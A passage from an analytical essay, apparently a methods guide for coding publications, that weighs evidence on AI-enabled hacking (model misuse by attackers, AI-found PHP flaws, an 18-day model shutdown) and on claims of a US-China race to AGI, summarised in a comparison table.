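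The attackers in these cases used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. The safeguards may have worked, the attackers may not have needed the stronger models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. An author who wants to restrict only the most powerful "frontier" models needs evidence that those models add to the danger, and these cases don't provide it.

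### Two flaws in PHP and an 18-day shutdown

In October 2026, AI helped defenders find two critical software flaws before attackers had used them widely. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, had issued urgent fixes on 21 October. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

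By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The lack of such reports could mean the fears were exaggerated or the fixes and restrictions worked. Five days is also a short time, and later attacks on websites without the fixes would be more informative.

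The flaws are good evidence that AI can help people find serious weaknesses in widely used software, but they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders found these flaws first, but they had to hurry because they feared attackers would use AI to exploit them before fixes were in place.

Four months earlier, in June, government action had taken two models offline for 18 days. One objection to the shutdown of Fable 5, one of the two, was that comparable models remained available. If so, attackers could have used those instead, and even if no attacks occurred during the 18 days, that would be little evidence that the shutdown prevented any. The shutdown shows that officials took the danger seriously enough to use an exceptional measure, but researchers who warned about hacking may not have supported it.

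### Both claims against each test

| Test | China is racing to AGI | Advanced models create serious hacking danger |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim name an actor, a capability and a likelihood? | It names China, but "AGI" is vague and estimates of likelihood are missing | Reports name attackers, models and losses, but seldom give a likelihood |
| Does it depend on secret evidence? | Possibly, since the commission had classified briefings | Partly. Companies hold most of the records, but Anthropic published one transcript |
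| Do its supporters respond to new evidence? | Mixed. Some still assert a race, while others describe a possible future one | Anthropic revised its explanation within six weeks |
| Do independent sources agree? | Not about AGI, though most agree about military and economic competition | Two developers and a government institute reported related incidents |
| Does the remedy fit? | A crash programme could start the race it is meant to win | Fixes and isolated tests fit. Removing two models fits poorly if similar ones remain |
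| Do its supporters treat comparable dangers alike? | The commission proposed for America what Helberg found alarming in China | Mostly. The incidents involved American models, and the attackers came from several countries |
| Could the claim help to make itself true? | Yes, if China responds to an American programme | Much less easily, though publicity could attract imitators |

A single code for "China" or "security" would hide most of these differences. When a publication mentions a race, coders should check whether its evidence concerns the race it describes. If it supports a claim about AGI with figures on military drones, coders should record that the claim has no evidence. Ten papers that cite the commission to show that an AGI race exists should count as one source, and the commission offered no evidence of such a race.

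The date of a publication matters too. In 2024, a warning that AI models would break into real systems was a prediction, but by late 2026 a researcher could cite cases. A sharp rise in papers about hacking after July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that researchers were adopting a fashionable frame. A similar rise in papers about a race to AGI after November 2024 would be harder to explain as a response to evidence, because the commission's report contained little new information about Chinese intentions.

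Coders still have to judge each publication separately, because an author can exaggerate a well-supported danger or write carefully about a doubtful one.
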